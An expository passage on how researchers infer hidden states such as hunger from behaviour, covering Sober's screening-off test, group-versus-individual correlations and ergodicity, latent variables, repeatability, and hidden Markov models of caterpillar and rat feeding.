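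A hidden state can still change what we should expect. Suppose two rats have both gone twelve hours without food, and one eats as soon as food appears while the other ignores it. A psychologist who uses only the hours of deprivation has to predict that both will press a bar equally hard for food an hour later. But if a state that varies among rats deprived for twelve hours affects both eating and pressing, we should expect the rat that ate to press harder. Skinner could reply that the rats must differ in some further feature of their history, and that he would look for it. He may be right, but until he finds it, whether a rat ate is the best available evidence of how hard it will press.

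### Sober's test

In *Black box inference*, Sober (1998) proposed an empirical test for comparing a model that places a hidden variable between observed causes and effects with a model that doesn't. He applied it to a conditioning experiment in which training one response also affected others, and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, that is, whether they form beliefs about what others see, want or know.

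The procedure needs at least two responses. If a stimulus *S* affects responses *R*₁ and *R*₂ by separate routes, and nothing else connects them, then they should be independent once *S* is held constant:

Pr(*R*₁ and *R*₂ | *S*) = Pr(*R*₁ | *S*) × Pr(*R*₂ | *S*)

Philosophers say that *S* "screens off" one response from the other, because anyone who knows *S* learns nothing about *R*₂ from seeing *R*₁. If *S* instead acts through a hidden state that raises the chance of both responses, and *S* doesn't fully determine that state, the responses should be positively correlated even when *S* is held constant, so the left-hand side will be larger than the right.

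Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, describes how Sober later developed the chimpanzee case in his book *Ockham's Razors*. Alicia Melis and colleagues had given chimpanzees chances to steal food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees overwhelmingly chose to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one and, in another task, to use a silent trapdoor rather than a noisy one. They might do this because they understand what the competitor can see and hear. Or they might have learned two separate rules, one about being out of a competitor's line of gaze and one about noise.

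Sober proposed giving the same chimpanzees both tasks in quick succession. If a chimpanzee chooses the opaque tunnel because it is thinking about what the competitor can see, it should also be more likely to think about what the competitor can hear and choose the silent trapdoor. If it has two unconnected rules, following one should not make it more likely to follow the other.

Andrews objects that a chimpanzee could connect the two tasks without thinking about minds. It might have learned that it gets food when competitors do not detect it, where "detect" means only that they respond, as litmus paper responds to acid. That single idea would cover both gaze and noise and produce the same correlation. She also doubts that the mind-reading explanation is more economical, since a chimpanzee would have to learn from the same experiences in either case. Her objection doesn't undermine Sober's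 test for a shared variable, but the test doesn't identify what that variable is.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to hunger. Suppose that a rat is either hungry or not, and that deprivation affects its behaviour only by changing the chance *p* that it is hungry. A hungry rat eats an offered pellet with probability 0.8, and a rat that isn't hungry eats it with probability 0.2. The probabilities that it will work at a bar for food are 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging over hungry and non-hungry rats gives

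P(eat) = 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

P(work) = 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.5*p*

Let *p* be 0.1 just after a meal, 0.5 after 12 hours and 0.9 after 24 hours. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a rat both eats and works. In the second-to-last column, one state affects both behaviours. In the last column, deprivation affects them through two separate states that happen to have the same probabilities.

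| Hours without food | *p* | P(eat) | P(work) | P(both), one state | P(both), separate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.434 | 0.407 |

An experimenter can't observe *p*, but can get rid of it by solving the first equation for *p* and putting the result into the second:

P(work) = 0.1 + (5/6)(P(eat) − 0.2)

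This is a straight line. If we plot eating against work, the points (0.26, 0.15), (0.50, 0.35) and (0.74, 0.55) all lie on it, and so must the point for any other length of deprivation. The experimenter doesn't have to know any of the probabilities in advance, but needs at least three conditions, because any two points lie on a line.

Suppose that a treatment such as a brain lesion gives the point (0.74, 0.15). These rats eat as often as rats that have fasted for 24 hours but work as seldom as rats that have just eaten. The eating implies that *p* is 0.9, and the work implies that it is 0.1. Among 100 rats with a true probability of 0.55, the share that work will typically be off by about 0.05, so chance could move a point slightly off the line but would hardly ever produce a gap of 0.40. Either the treatment affects at least one of the behaviours by a route other than hunger, or it changes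 how rats behave when they are hungry, or the assumption that rats are simply hungry or not hungry is wrong.

That last possibility weakens the test considerably. For example, hunger might have three levels. Sated rats eat and work with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, mildly hungry rats with 0.8 and 0.2, and very hungry rats with 0.8 and 0.6. A group that is 10% sated and 90% very hungry gives the point (0.74, 0.55), which is on the line. A group that is 10% sated, 80% mildly hungry and 10% very hungry gives (0.74, 0.23), which is well below it. All of the influence on behaviour still passes through one state, but a point can fall anywhere in the triangle whose corners are the three levels. With more levels, the permitted region can grow further, until almost no behaviour would count against a single state.

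Measuring more behaviours restores some of the test's power. With three behaviours, each condition becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and a state with three levels confines all the points to a plane. Any three points lie on a plane, so the experimenter needs at least four conditions. Researchers who have long records of the same animals can instead fit latent-state models, which estimate the number of levels from how behaviour changes over time.

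The straight line also fails to distinguish one state from two. As the last column of the table shows, the three points would be exactly the same if deprivation acted through two separate states with equal probabilities. Sober's test can distinguish the two cases. Out of 100 rats deprived for 12 hours, about 25 should both eat and work if there is one state, but only 17 or 18 if there are two. The experimenter has to test each rat on both behaviours, using a pellet too small to satisfy the rat so that the first test doesn't affect the second. The experimenter also has to consider whether some rats are greedier than others all their lives, since a lasting trait would make eating and working go together just as a temporary state would.

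The table also shows how a single state can produce the weak correlations Hinde pointed to. Among the rats deprived for 12 hours, the correlation between eating and working is only 0.31, even though one state carries all of deprivation's influence on both. Among those deprived for 24 hours it is 0.12, because nearly all of them are hungry and the state varies little. We should therefore expect weak correlations when measures share a state but are unreliable. Miller's rats with damaged brains are much better evidence against a single hunger variable, because their measures moved in opposite directions.

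### When the measures agree

Young and Brown describe experiments in which Frank Beach measured how vigorously male rats mated and how fast they ran down an alley to a receptive female. After he castrated them, mating gradually declined and the rats ran more slowly, until many didn't leave the starting box. Daily testosterone injections then restored both behaviours. Since the two behaviours use different movements but changed together with the hormone, it is reasonable to think that the hormone acts on something they share.

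This something may not be a single sexual drive, because testosterone reaches the whole body and could act separately on the muscles, the genitals and several parts of the brain. Separate effects could still make the group averages rise and fall together, just as two states that deprivation raises in step could still produce the straight line. It would help to know whether, among rats on the same dose, those that mated most also ran fastest. Another treatment that affected only one of the two behaviours would show that they have at least partly separate causes. Experiments on the brain's feeding circuits can provide the same kind of evidence about hunger.

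Even good evidence that behaviours share a cause doesn't establish what that cause is. The OECS gives an example from research on young children. At around 18 months, children begin to sort objects into groups spontaneously and to ask for the names of everything. Around the same time, they start to solve problems about hidden objects and to use the word "gone". Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff argued that a general improvement in memory or attention could not explain this, because the changes were correlated within each pair but not between the pairs. This is evidence for a separate common cause behind each pair, but it doesn't prove their theory that each cause is a new way of representing the world.

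A researcher can use the same pattern to separate hunger from general arousal. If a fast makes rats eat more, press harder for food and tolerate more quinine in their food, arousal could explain all three changes. If the same rats press no harder for water or for access to a mate, arousal becomes a poor explanation, since it should affect those responses too. The shared state would then be directed towards food. It might still be narrower than hunger, such as a stronger liking for the taste of the pellets, which the researcher could check by offering the rats a different food.

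## Can differences between individuals reveal a state that changes within each of them?

If an experimenter tests each rat only once, Sober's test can't distinguish rats that are hungry today from rats that have always been greedy. Suppose that half of the imaginary rats deprived for 12 hours are greedy for life and always behave as the hungry rats did, while the other half always behave as the rats that weren't hungry did. About 25 out of 100 will both eat and work, the same number as if a temporary hunger were responsible.

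As with the stocks of flies, a second round of tests helps, but only if the gap between tests is longer than the supposed state lasts. Suppose the experimenter waits a week and again withholds food for 12 hours. If half the rats are greedy for life, about 34 of the 100 should eat the pellet both times. If a rat's hunger in the second week is unrelated to its hunger in the first, only about 25 should. But if the second test comes an hour after the first, the hungry rats will still be hungry, and about 34 will eat both times whether the difference between rats is lifelong or temporary.

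### Three animals over three days

Lasting differences between animals can also reverse a pattern. In this invented example, an observer records how much three animals eat (in grams) and how far they walk (in hundreds of metres) on each of three days.

| Animal | Day 1 (food, distance) | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average | Correlation within the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | −1 |
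| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | −1 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 | −1 |

If the observer pools all nine records, the correlation between food and distance walked is +0.8, but within each animal, more food always goes with less walking.

The animals differ so much from one another that the daily changes within them hardly affect the correlation of +0.8. For each of the nine records, the difference from the overall average of 5 for food is multiplied by the difference from the overall average for distance. The products add up to 48, with differences between the animals' averages contributing +54 and daily changes within the animals contributing −6. Dividing 48 by 60, the sum of squared differences for either measure, gives 0.8.

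An observer who saw each animal only once would do no better. There are 27 ways to choose one day for each animal, and every one gives a correlation of at least +0.74 between eating and walking. Within each animal, however, the two behaviours move in opposite directions, as they would if hunger made an animal walk in search of food and a large meal made it rest. The correlation between animals may only reflect their size, if C is the largest and A the smallest, though the observer could reasonably attribute it to a shared state, such as general arousal, that makes some animals both eat and walk more.

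The correlation of −1 doesn't prove that hunger is responsible. All three animals eat more and walk less from one day to the next, so colder weather could have affected them all at once. Weather would be a much poorer explanation if the observer interrupted each animal's food supply on a different day and each animal's behaviour changed after its own interruption.

The same reversal can occur in real behaviour. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, describe a standard example from typing. People who type faster than others tend to make fewer errors, because they are better typists, but any one of them makes more errors when forced to type faster.

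### When a group's pattern holds for its members

The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this problem prominent with *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). "Idiographic" means concerned with the single individual. Molenaar borrowed the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if observing many individuals at one moment gives the same averages, variances and correlations as observing one individual over a long time.

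*On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) gives two conditions for ergodicity when the measurements follow a normal distribution. First, the process must be stable over time. Its average must stay constant, it must have no cycles, and the relationship between two measurements must depend only on how far apart in time they are. Second, every individual must follow exactly the same model, with the same average and the same relationships between measurements. If either condition fails, Molenaar argues, there is "no lawful relation" between the structure of differences across individuals and that of change within them.

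Hunger will often fail both conditions. If an animal feeds at regular times, its hunger rises and falls each day, so an observer who records every animal at noon learns only how animals differ at noon. Animals also differ in size and appetite, and may differ in how they show hunger. The review *Individual differences in the interoceptive states of hunger, fullness and thirst* (2015) found that people vary in how they use and combine bodily sensations, motivation, feelings and thoughts to perceive these states.

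Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, think this way of stating the problem is too strict. A process can fail the conditions slightly or badly, and researchers can often still draw conclusions about individuals after accounting for how they differ. For example, the three animals differ only in their average levels, so if we subtract each animal's average from its own records, all three follow the same rule, and we can learn about the other two from one animal's records.

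Adolf and Fried are right about this, but their correction doesn't help an observer who has seen each animal only once, because subtracting an animal's average requires several records of that animal. The observer could adjust for body size instead if size were the only reason C ate and walked more than A, but couldn't check that from a single round of records.

### How large the mismatch is in people

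Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the mismatch between correlations within a person and correlations between people in six datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. In each dataset, the same people had reported their moods or had their heart activity recorded many times. The researchers arranged the data in a grid, with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. A correlation calculated down a column describes one person over time, and a correlation calculated along a row describes how people differed on one occasion. Both came from the same records, so studying different people couldn't explain any mismatch.

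The first set came from 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder, depression or both. They rated their feelings from 0 to 100 on their phones four times a day for 30 days. The correlations below are averages over all rows or all columns.

| Pair of ratings | Across people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
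| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 |

People differed widely around these averages. For depressed mood and worry, the correlation ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. If everyone's true correlation were 0.40, chance would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 with about 130 ratings per person. The actual standard deviation was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the influence of each rating on the next, so chance explains little of the variation between people.

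The average correlations across people and within them disagreed in five of the nine comparisons from the six sets, but agreed fairly well in the other four. In one set of depressed patients, for example, positive and negative feelings had an average correlation of −0.26 across people and −0.33 within them. The first set may have shown a larger gap partly because it mixed patients with healthy people. Patients probably rated both their depression and their worry higher than healthy people did, which would raise the correlation across people, just as C's large appetite and long walks did.

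Fisher and colleagues also emphasise that correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much from person to person as from one occasion to another. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because each occasion involved largely the same people. Lasting differences among them would keep the correlation similar across occasions, however much the individuals' own patterns differed. The range of the individuals' correlations is better evidence that a group's correlation may not describe its members.

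Because the numbers come from people reporting their feelings, they don't apply to rats or flies, but biologists face the same problem. Uncommon Ground (2018), a blog hosted by the University of Connecticut, applied the findings to plants. Most of the known worldwide associations among leaf traits come from comparing the averages of different species. The blog argues that finding out what produces those associations within individual plants requires measuring individual plants and the places where they grow.

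### What a hidden variable explains

Psychologists often explain a pattern of scores by a latent variable, an unobserved quantity such as intelligence that influences all the scores. Thirst in Miller's work is also a latent variable. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) asked what such a variable explains when researchers test each of many people only once.

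Suppose people with John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 chance of answering a certain question correctly. This might mean that John himself would get it right 70% of the time, or that 70% of the people at his level would always get it right and the other 30% never would. The data are the same either way, just as a single round of sugar tests looks the same whether each fly's response varies or each fly always responds the same way. To test John directly, a researcher would have to ask him the same question repeatedly and wipe his memory each time. Offering a fly the same sugar on many days is easier, although flies also learn and age.

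Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a latent variable of this kind can explain why people differ, but not why any one person answers as they do. The usual model gives each person a fixed level, which can't explain changes in that person's behaviour. On their account, the data support only the claim that someone less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower than he did, not that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent.

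They contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as being taller would, so a difference in height has the same effect within one person as between two. Hunger may be more like height in this respect, since an experimenter can make a rat hungrier by withholding food. But researchers still have to show that a rat that has fasted behaves like a rat that was always more eager for food. The fasted rat might eat faster, for example, while the other eats at an ordinary speed for longer.

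Borsboom and colleagues suggest that changeable conditions such as mood and arousal could vary along the same dimension within people as between them. They call a construct like this "locally homogeneous". A construct is "locally heterogeneous" if its structure differs from one person to another, and "locally irrelevant" if it is so stable that it explains differences between people but no changes within them, as lifelong greed would be. Hunger can't be locally irrelevant, because a motivational state has to change within an individual. But it could be locally heterogeneous if food deprivation made some animals both eat and walk more, and made others only eat more.

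A model can fit a group's data well even if it is wrong for most of the individuals. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which each individual followed a different model, some with one latent variable and others with two or more. When the researchers analysed data from all the individuals at a single moment, a simple model with one or two latent variables fitted excellently, even if most individuals had a different structure. Miller's diagram might therefore fit a single round of tests on many rats even if drinking, bar pressing and tolerance of quinine had no shared cause in most of them.

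Some philosophers and psychologists would reject the idea of a cause that operates only between individuals. Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each individual. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. The dispute matters more for intelligence than for hunger, because both sides can agree that hunger must act within the animal.

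### Separating lasting differences from changes

The remedy is to record each animal repeatedly and to analyse its average separately from its changes. For the three animals, we can write

distance = *a* + *b*₁ × (the animal's average food) + *b*₂ × (today's food − the animal's average food)

where *b*₁ describes how animals differ and *b*₂ describes how each animal changes. The values *a* = 0, *b*₁ = +1 and *b*₂ = −1 reproduce all nine records exactly. On day 1, for example, animal A ate 1 gram less than its average of 2, so the equation gives a distance of 2 + 1 = 3. An analysis with only one slope for food would have to blend *b*₁ with *b*₂, and would get a positive number that is wrong for every animal.

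Researchers can let *b*₂ differ from animal to animal, and mixed hidden Markov models allow similar differences when the states are unobserved. Fisher and colleagues are wary of the usual models of this sort because these models treat each individual as a deviation from a group average instead of starting from the individual. Researchers can instead analyse each animal separately and then compare the results, but this needs long records. With only three daily records, two unrelated, normally distributed measures would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. When there are only a few records per animal, it is hard to avoid using the group's data to help estimate each animal's results.

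Repeated records also make it possible to calculate repeatability, the share of the variation that lies between individuals:

repeatability = *V*_between / (*V*_between + *V*_within)

Here *V*_between is the variance of the individuals' long-run averages, and *V*_within is the variance of each individual's behaviour around its own average. The fixed stock of flies has a repeatability of 1, the changeable stock has 0, and the mixed stock has 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38.

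For food eaten by the three animals, the variance within each animal is 1 and the variance of their averages is 9. Because each average covers only three days, variation within animals adds 1/3 to the variance of the averages. Subtracting 1/3 from 9 leaves about 8.67 for *V*_between, so the repeatability is 8.67/9.67, or about 0.90. The repeatability of distance is the same. An observer who saw the animals once would therefore mostly be seeing lasting differences.

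Researchers who study animal personality use repeatability to decide whether individuals have a stable temperament. They measure the same behaviour several times in each animal, and if repeatability is clearly above zero, they conclude that some animals are consistently bolder or more active than others. The zebrafish, for example, had a repeatability of 0.56 for time in the middle of the tank. These researchers treat variation within an animal mostly as noise around its temperament, but someone looking for hunger is interested in part of that variation.

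Low repeatability is not evidence of hunger, because *V*_within also includes chance, measurement error and changes in the surroundings. High repeatability doesn't rule hunger out, either. A temporary state looks like temperament if the tests are close together, as with the rats tested twice in an hour. An animal that uses energy unusually fast might also be hungrier than its neighbours on most days, and the lasting difference would then be in how often it is hungry. An experimenter could test this by comparing the animals after each has eaten as much as it wants. A difference that disappears then is more likely to have come from hunger than one that remains.

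### Identical animals that differ

Genetically identical animals raised alike can still differ throughout their lives. An experimenter who uses them therefore cannot assume that any difference in their behaviour comes from a temporary state or from chance on the day.

In *Neuromodulatory Control of Long-Term Behavioral Patterns and Individuality across Development*, Stern, Kirst and Bargmann (2017) followed individual *C. elegans* worms from hatching to adulthood. The worms had the same genes and lived in the same kind of uniform, food-rich surroundings, but some roamed consistently more than others from one stage of development to the next. Worms that couldn't make serotonin, a chemical that modifies the activity of nerve cells, differed less consistently from one another.

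*Stochasticity, Individuality and Behavior* (Honegger and de Bivort, 2018) reviews such findings in several species. Chance events during development, such as small differences in how nerve cells connect or how active a gene is, can leave identical animals with different nervous systems. These events end early in life, but their effects on behaviour can last. Similarly, runs of one language model may differ because a random word choice early in a run can influence everything that follows.

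Lasting differences between individuals are easy to mistake for hunger. *C. elegans* without food first searches a small area and then disperses, so a worm that travels widely looks like one that has run out of food. But temperament could also explain why one worm roams more than another, even if both have the same genes and have had the same food. It becomes a better explanation than a passing state if the same worm still roams more on each of the next two days.

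Worms also change within much shorter periods. For *Whole-organism behavioral profiling reveals a role for dopamine*, Cermak, Yu and colleagues (2020) filmed 30 well-fed adults for six hours each on an even layer of bacteria and fitted a latent-state model to their changing postures. The best model had nine states. In one, the worms roamed quickly, typically for tens of seconds to many minutes. In the other eight, which lasted about ten seconds on average, they stayed in a small area in different postures.

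The films show individual worms switching between roaming and staying put. A single photograph would show some worms doing each, much as it would if they had lasting differences in temperament. The films also provide evidence against hunger as the cause of the switching, since the worms had plenty of food and fed at the same rate in all nine states. Their rate of egg-laying, by contrast, was highest when they roamed. So a changeable internal state may well explain the movement, but that state need not be related to hunger.

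Cermak and colleagues note that serotonin also helps to start and maintain the periods when a worm stays put. It therefore seems to influence both a temporary state and a lasting difference between individuals. A researcher who found that a roaming worm had less serotonin activity than its neighbour still wouldn't know whether the worm was in a roaming phase or had always been a roamer.

### What many individuals do provide

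Testing many animals once each can reveal a change within individuals if the experimenter randomly assigns the animals to different treatments. Suppose an experimenter uses coin tosses to divide flies into two large groups, then starves one group for a day and feeds the other. Greedy and indifferent flies will be spread about evenly between the groups. If 40% of the starved flies drink sugar water and 20% of the fed ones do, lasting temperament can't explain the gap unless the coin tosses happened to put more of the greedy flies in the starved group.

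The flies in the starved group would have behaved differently, on average, if the experimenter had fed them. Adolf and Fried make this point about medical trials, where random assignment lets researchers interpret a treatment's effect as an effect within the average person, provided that the effect is stable over time. A difference between randomly assigned groups is much stronger evidence of a changeable condition than the unassigned differences between the flies that happened to drink and those that didn't among the fifty.

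Larger groups also make the estimate more precise. With 50 flies in each group, chance would typically shift the gap of 20 percentage points up or down by about 9 points, compared with about 3 points with 500 in each.

The same average effect could arise if starvation raised every fly's chance of drinking from 0.2 to 0.4, or if it turned one fly in five from a certain refuser into a certain drinker and left the rest unaffected. We could distinguish these cases by testing each fly several times starved and several times fed, in random order. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) argue that experimental psychologists sometimes choose designs that don't let them answer questions about individuals, and often report only group results even when their designs would let them.

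Differences between individuals can help narrow down theories even when nobody assigned them at random. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing people, although the disease develops within each person. They recommend working out what a theory predicts about variation between individuals and within each individual, then checking both predictions. For example, the theory that one changing state makes the three animals eat and walk more predicts a positive correlation between eating and walking across animals, if they happen to be in different states when observed, and also within each animal. The snapshots agree with the prediction across animals, but the daily records contradict the prediction within each animal.

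Studying several animals also protects against mistaking one animal's peculiarity for a trait of the species. Cermak and colleagues reliably obtained the same result when they fitted their model to different sets of worms, so a single odd worm can't have produced the nine states. Some worms may still lack some of the nine, because two groups could resemble each other even if their members differed. An experimenter can look for such differences by fitting a separate model to each worm's six hours of data.

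## How do statistical models recover hidden states from records of behaviour?

Cermak and colleagues used a latent-state model to find their nine states in worms. The basic model of this kind is the hidden Markov model. *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (McClintock, Langrock and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an animal that is always either hungry or sated, while an observer records only whether it is feeding.

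The model needs three sets of probabilities: how likely the animal is to be in each state when the record begins, how likely it is to feed in each state, and how likely it is to switch states between one observation and the next. A single observation is not enough to identify the animal's state, because a hungry animal may pause and a sated one may nibble.

To keep the calculations manageable, the model assumes that the animal's next state depends only on its present one (the Markov property), and that what it does at any moment depends only on its state at that moment. In such a model, an animal that has been hungry for an hour is no more likely to become sated in the next minute than one that has just become hungry. The model also assumes that eating doesn't reduce hunger, which is plainly wrong for real animals.

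### Three minutes by hand

Suppose an observer checks an animal once a minute. A hungry animal feeds with probability 0.8 and a sated one with probability 0.2, and either stays in its state until the next minute with probability 0.9. At first the observer thinks the animal is as likely to be hungry as sated. Then it feeds, and by Bayes' rule

P(hungry) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

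It may switch states before the next observation, so the forecast for the second minute is a little lower:

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

In the second minute the animal pauses. A hungry animal pauses with probability 0.2 and a sated one with probability 0.8, so

P(hungry) = (0.74 × 0.2) / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 0.42

In the model, one pause in feeding does not settle whether hunger has ended, and a second pause would lower the probability of hunger to 0.16. An observer who equated hunger with feeding would conclude after the first pause that the hunger had ended.

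If the animal feeds in the third minute instead, the observer should also revise the estimate for the second minute, when the animal paused. A hungry animal has a 0.74 chance of feeding a minute later, compared with 0.26 for a sated one, so the probability that the animal was hungry during the pause rises from 0.42 to 0.67.

Researchers don't know the 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 in advance, so they look for the values that make the whole record most probable. With the values above, the chance that the animal feeds in both of the first two minutes is 0.5 × (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), or 0.322, compared with 0.25 for an animal that feeds at random half the time. Runs of feeding are therefore evidence for the model with hidden states, and with a long record researchers can distinguish a fly with a lasting state from one that drinks at random. But runs show only that something persists, and it might be something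 in the surroundings.

### Caterpillars that eat until they are sated

*Modeling Time Series of Animal Behavior by Means of a Latent‐State Model* (Zucchini, Raubenheimer and MacDonald, 2008) extended the hidden Markov model so that feeding affects the state. *A model for animal behaviour which incorporates feedback* (Zucchini and MacDonald, 2009) gives the equations and results in full.

Observers recorded once a minute whether each of eight caterpillars of the moth *Helicoverpa armigera* was feeding, for 1,132 minutes (almost 19 hours). Each caterpillar lived alone, and its food composition, temperature and lighting were constant, so changes in the surroundings are unlikely to explain changes in its feeding. The researchers left out one caterpillar, which first ate its moulted skin and did not start on the food for 6.2 hours.

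The model adds a "nutrient level" *N* between 0 and 1. If *X*ₜ is 1 when the caterpillar feeds in minute *t* and 0 when it doesn't, then

*N*ₜ = λ*X*ₜ + (1 − λ)*N*ₜ₋₁

where λ sets how quickly the level responds to feeding. The best estimate of λ for the first caterpillar was 0.027. Starting from a level of 0.300, a minute of feeding would raise it to 0.319 and a minute without food would lower it to 0.292. If the caterpillar stopped eating altogether, the level would halve about every 25 minutes.

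The nutrient level then alters the chance of switching:

logit P(stay hungry) = α₀ + α₁*N*ₜ

logit P(stay sated) = β₀ + β₁*N*ₜ

The logit of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, so these equations never produce a probability below 0 or above 1. For the first caterpillar, α₀ was 5.807, α₁ was −11.257, β₀ was 2.283 and β₁ was 2.301. Its nutrient level ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. When hungry, a caterpillar with these values has about a 1% chance of becoming sated by the next minute at a nutrient level of 0.1, and a 46% chance at 0.5. When sated, its chance of becoming hungry falls from about 7.5% to 3% over the same range. So this caterpillar's nutrient level affected the end of a meal much more than the start. In the other six, the start of a meal depended on it more steeply.

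Across the seven caterpillars, the estimated probability of feeding ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 in the hungry state and was below 0.01 in the sated state.

The first caterpillar had 58 runs of uninterrupted feeding, averaging 5.4 minutes. The model's most probable sequence of states had 41 hungry spells, averaging 8.1 minutes, because brief pauses usually did not end a spell. Across all seven caterpillars, there were 23% fewer hungry spells than feeding runs, and the spells were 45% longer. An observer who treated every pause as the end of hunger would have counted too many hungry spells and underestimated their length.

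Zucchini and his colleagues tested the model by comparing its forecast for each minute with what the caterpillar did. They found no clear misfit for six of the seven caterpillars, but judged the model unsatisfactory for the third caterpillar, which stopped feeding more than two hours before the end of the record.

For all seven, a higher nutrient level made hunger more likely to end and satiety more likely to last. The equations allowed the opposite result, so this is evidence that recent feeding matters. It is weaker evidence about nutrients. Zucchini and MacDonald say that *N* should correspond roughly to nutrients in the blood, but they calculated it from the feeding record without measuring the blood. *N* rises during any long meal, so a caterpillar that stopped because its jaws were tired could produce the same result. An experimenter could help separate these explanations by diluting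 the food, which would provide fewer nutrients for the same amount of chewing.

### From one animal to many

The caterpillars had similar ancestry and upbringing, yet their nutrient levels took anywhere from about 7 to 25 minutes to halve. The researchers compared five ways of modelling the seven caterpillars together. Every version gave each caterpillar its own starting nutrient level.

| What the caterpillars share | Estimated quantities | AIC | BIC |
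|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 4,397.0 | 4,787.7 |
| Feeding probabilities | 44 | 4,395.3 | 4,702.4 |
| Feeding probabilities and switching equations | 20 | 4,478.5 | 4,618.0 |
| All of these and λ | 14 | 4,559.0 | 4,656.7 |
| Feeding probabilities and switching equations, with each λ drawn from one distribution | 15 | 4,490.2 | 4,594.8 |

The last model treats λ as a random effect. It assumes that each caterpillar's λ comes from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, and estimates the curve's centre and spread rather than seven separate values. This adds only one quantity to the model in which every caterpillar has the same λ, but makes the records about 10¹⁵ times as probable, which is strong evidence that the caterpillars differed.

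Lower scores are better in the last two columns. AIC is the score by Akaike that Sober used, multiplied by −2, so each estimated quantity adds 2 points. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, adds the logarithm of the number of observations for each quantity, which is nearly 9 points here. The second model, in which each caterpillar has its own switching equations, has the lowest AIC, but the last model, in which all seven share the same equations, has the lowest BIC. It is therefore unclear from these records whether the seven caterpillars become hungry and sated by the same rule.

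Random effects become more useful as the number of animals grows. In 2012, Schliehe-Diecks, Kappeler and Langrock used mixed hidden Markov models, which include random effects, for 54 grey mouse lemurs. Giving each of 54 animals its own eight quantities, as in the first row, would require 432 quantities.

### Hungry and sated rats

A statistical model of each animal's record can also reveal changes that averages hide. If a rat jumps from slow to fast pressing at a different moment in each trial, the average over trials will show a gradual increase that did not happen in any single trial.

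In *The effects of motivation on response rate*, Eldar, Morris and Niv (2011) used hidden states to compare 19 hungry rats with 19 sated ones. The hungry rats had food for only two hours a day, while the sated rats could always eat in their home cages. Both groups pressed a lever for sugar, which came with the first press after a random interval of 15 to 45 seconds. Pressing faster therefore brought little extra sugar, so the rats were fairly free to set their own pace.

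In this model, each hidden state corresponds to a typical gap between presses, and a reward can trigger a switch between states. The researchers fitted models with one to four states to each rat and used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose among them.

| | Sated rats | Hungry rats |
|---|---|---|
| Presses per minute | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rats with two states | 9 | 5 |
| Rats with three states | 8 | 13 |
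| Rats with four states | 2 | 1 |
| Time in states faster than 10 presses a minute | 32% | 52% |
| Time in states faster than 30 presses a minute | 1% | 19% |

None of these states is hunger. After a reward, every rat almost always moved into a slow state, in which it was probably eating the sugar or waiting. Someone with only the lever records who called the slow state "sated" would have concluded that deprived rats were sated about every half minute. Eldar and colleagues knew which rats were hungry because they had withheld the food. They then used the model to show that hunger added faster states and kept the rats in them for longer.

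In *The homeostatic dynamics of feeding behaviour identify novel mechanisms of anorectic agents*, McGrath, Spreckley and colleagues (2019) modelled how rats' feeding depends on stomach fullness, a continuous variable that rises as a rat eats. After each bout of eating, the rat either pauses briefly or ends the meal, and the fuller its stomach, the more likely it is to end the meal. Fullness also affects the length of the interval between meals, but not the length of the brief pauses.

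When the rat isn't eating, *x* falls at the rate *k*√*x*, where *k* sets how fast the stomach empties. The square root of *x* therefore falls at the constant rate *k*/2, so a stomach that starts at *x*₀ is empty after 2√*x*₀/*k*. Four times as much food takes twice as long to clear. In the caterpillar model, by contrast, the nutrient level halves over each fixed interval and never reaches zero.

When rats with unlimited food ate during the day, their inactive period, the average interval between meals closely matched the time the stomach took to empty. An empty stomach seems to have been the main signal to eat. At night, or after a fast, the chance of starting a meal rose gradually as the stomach emptied.

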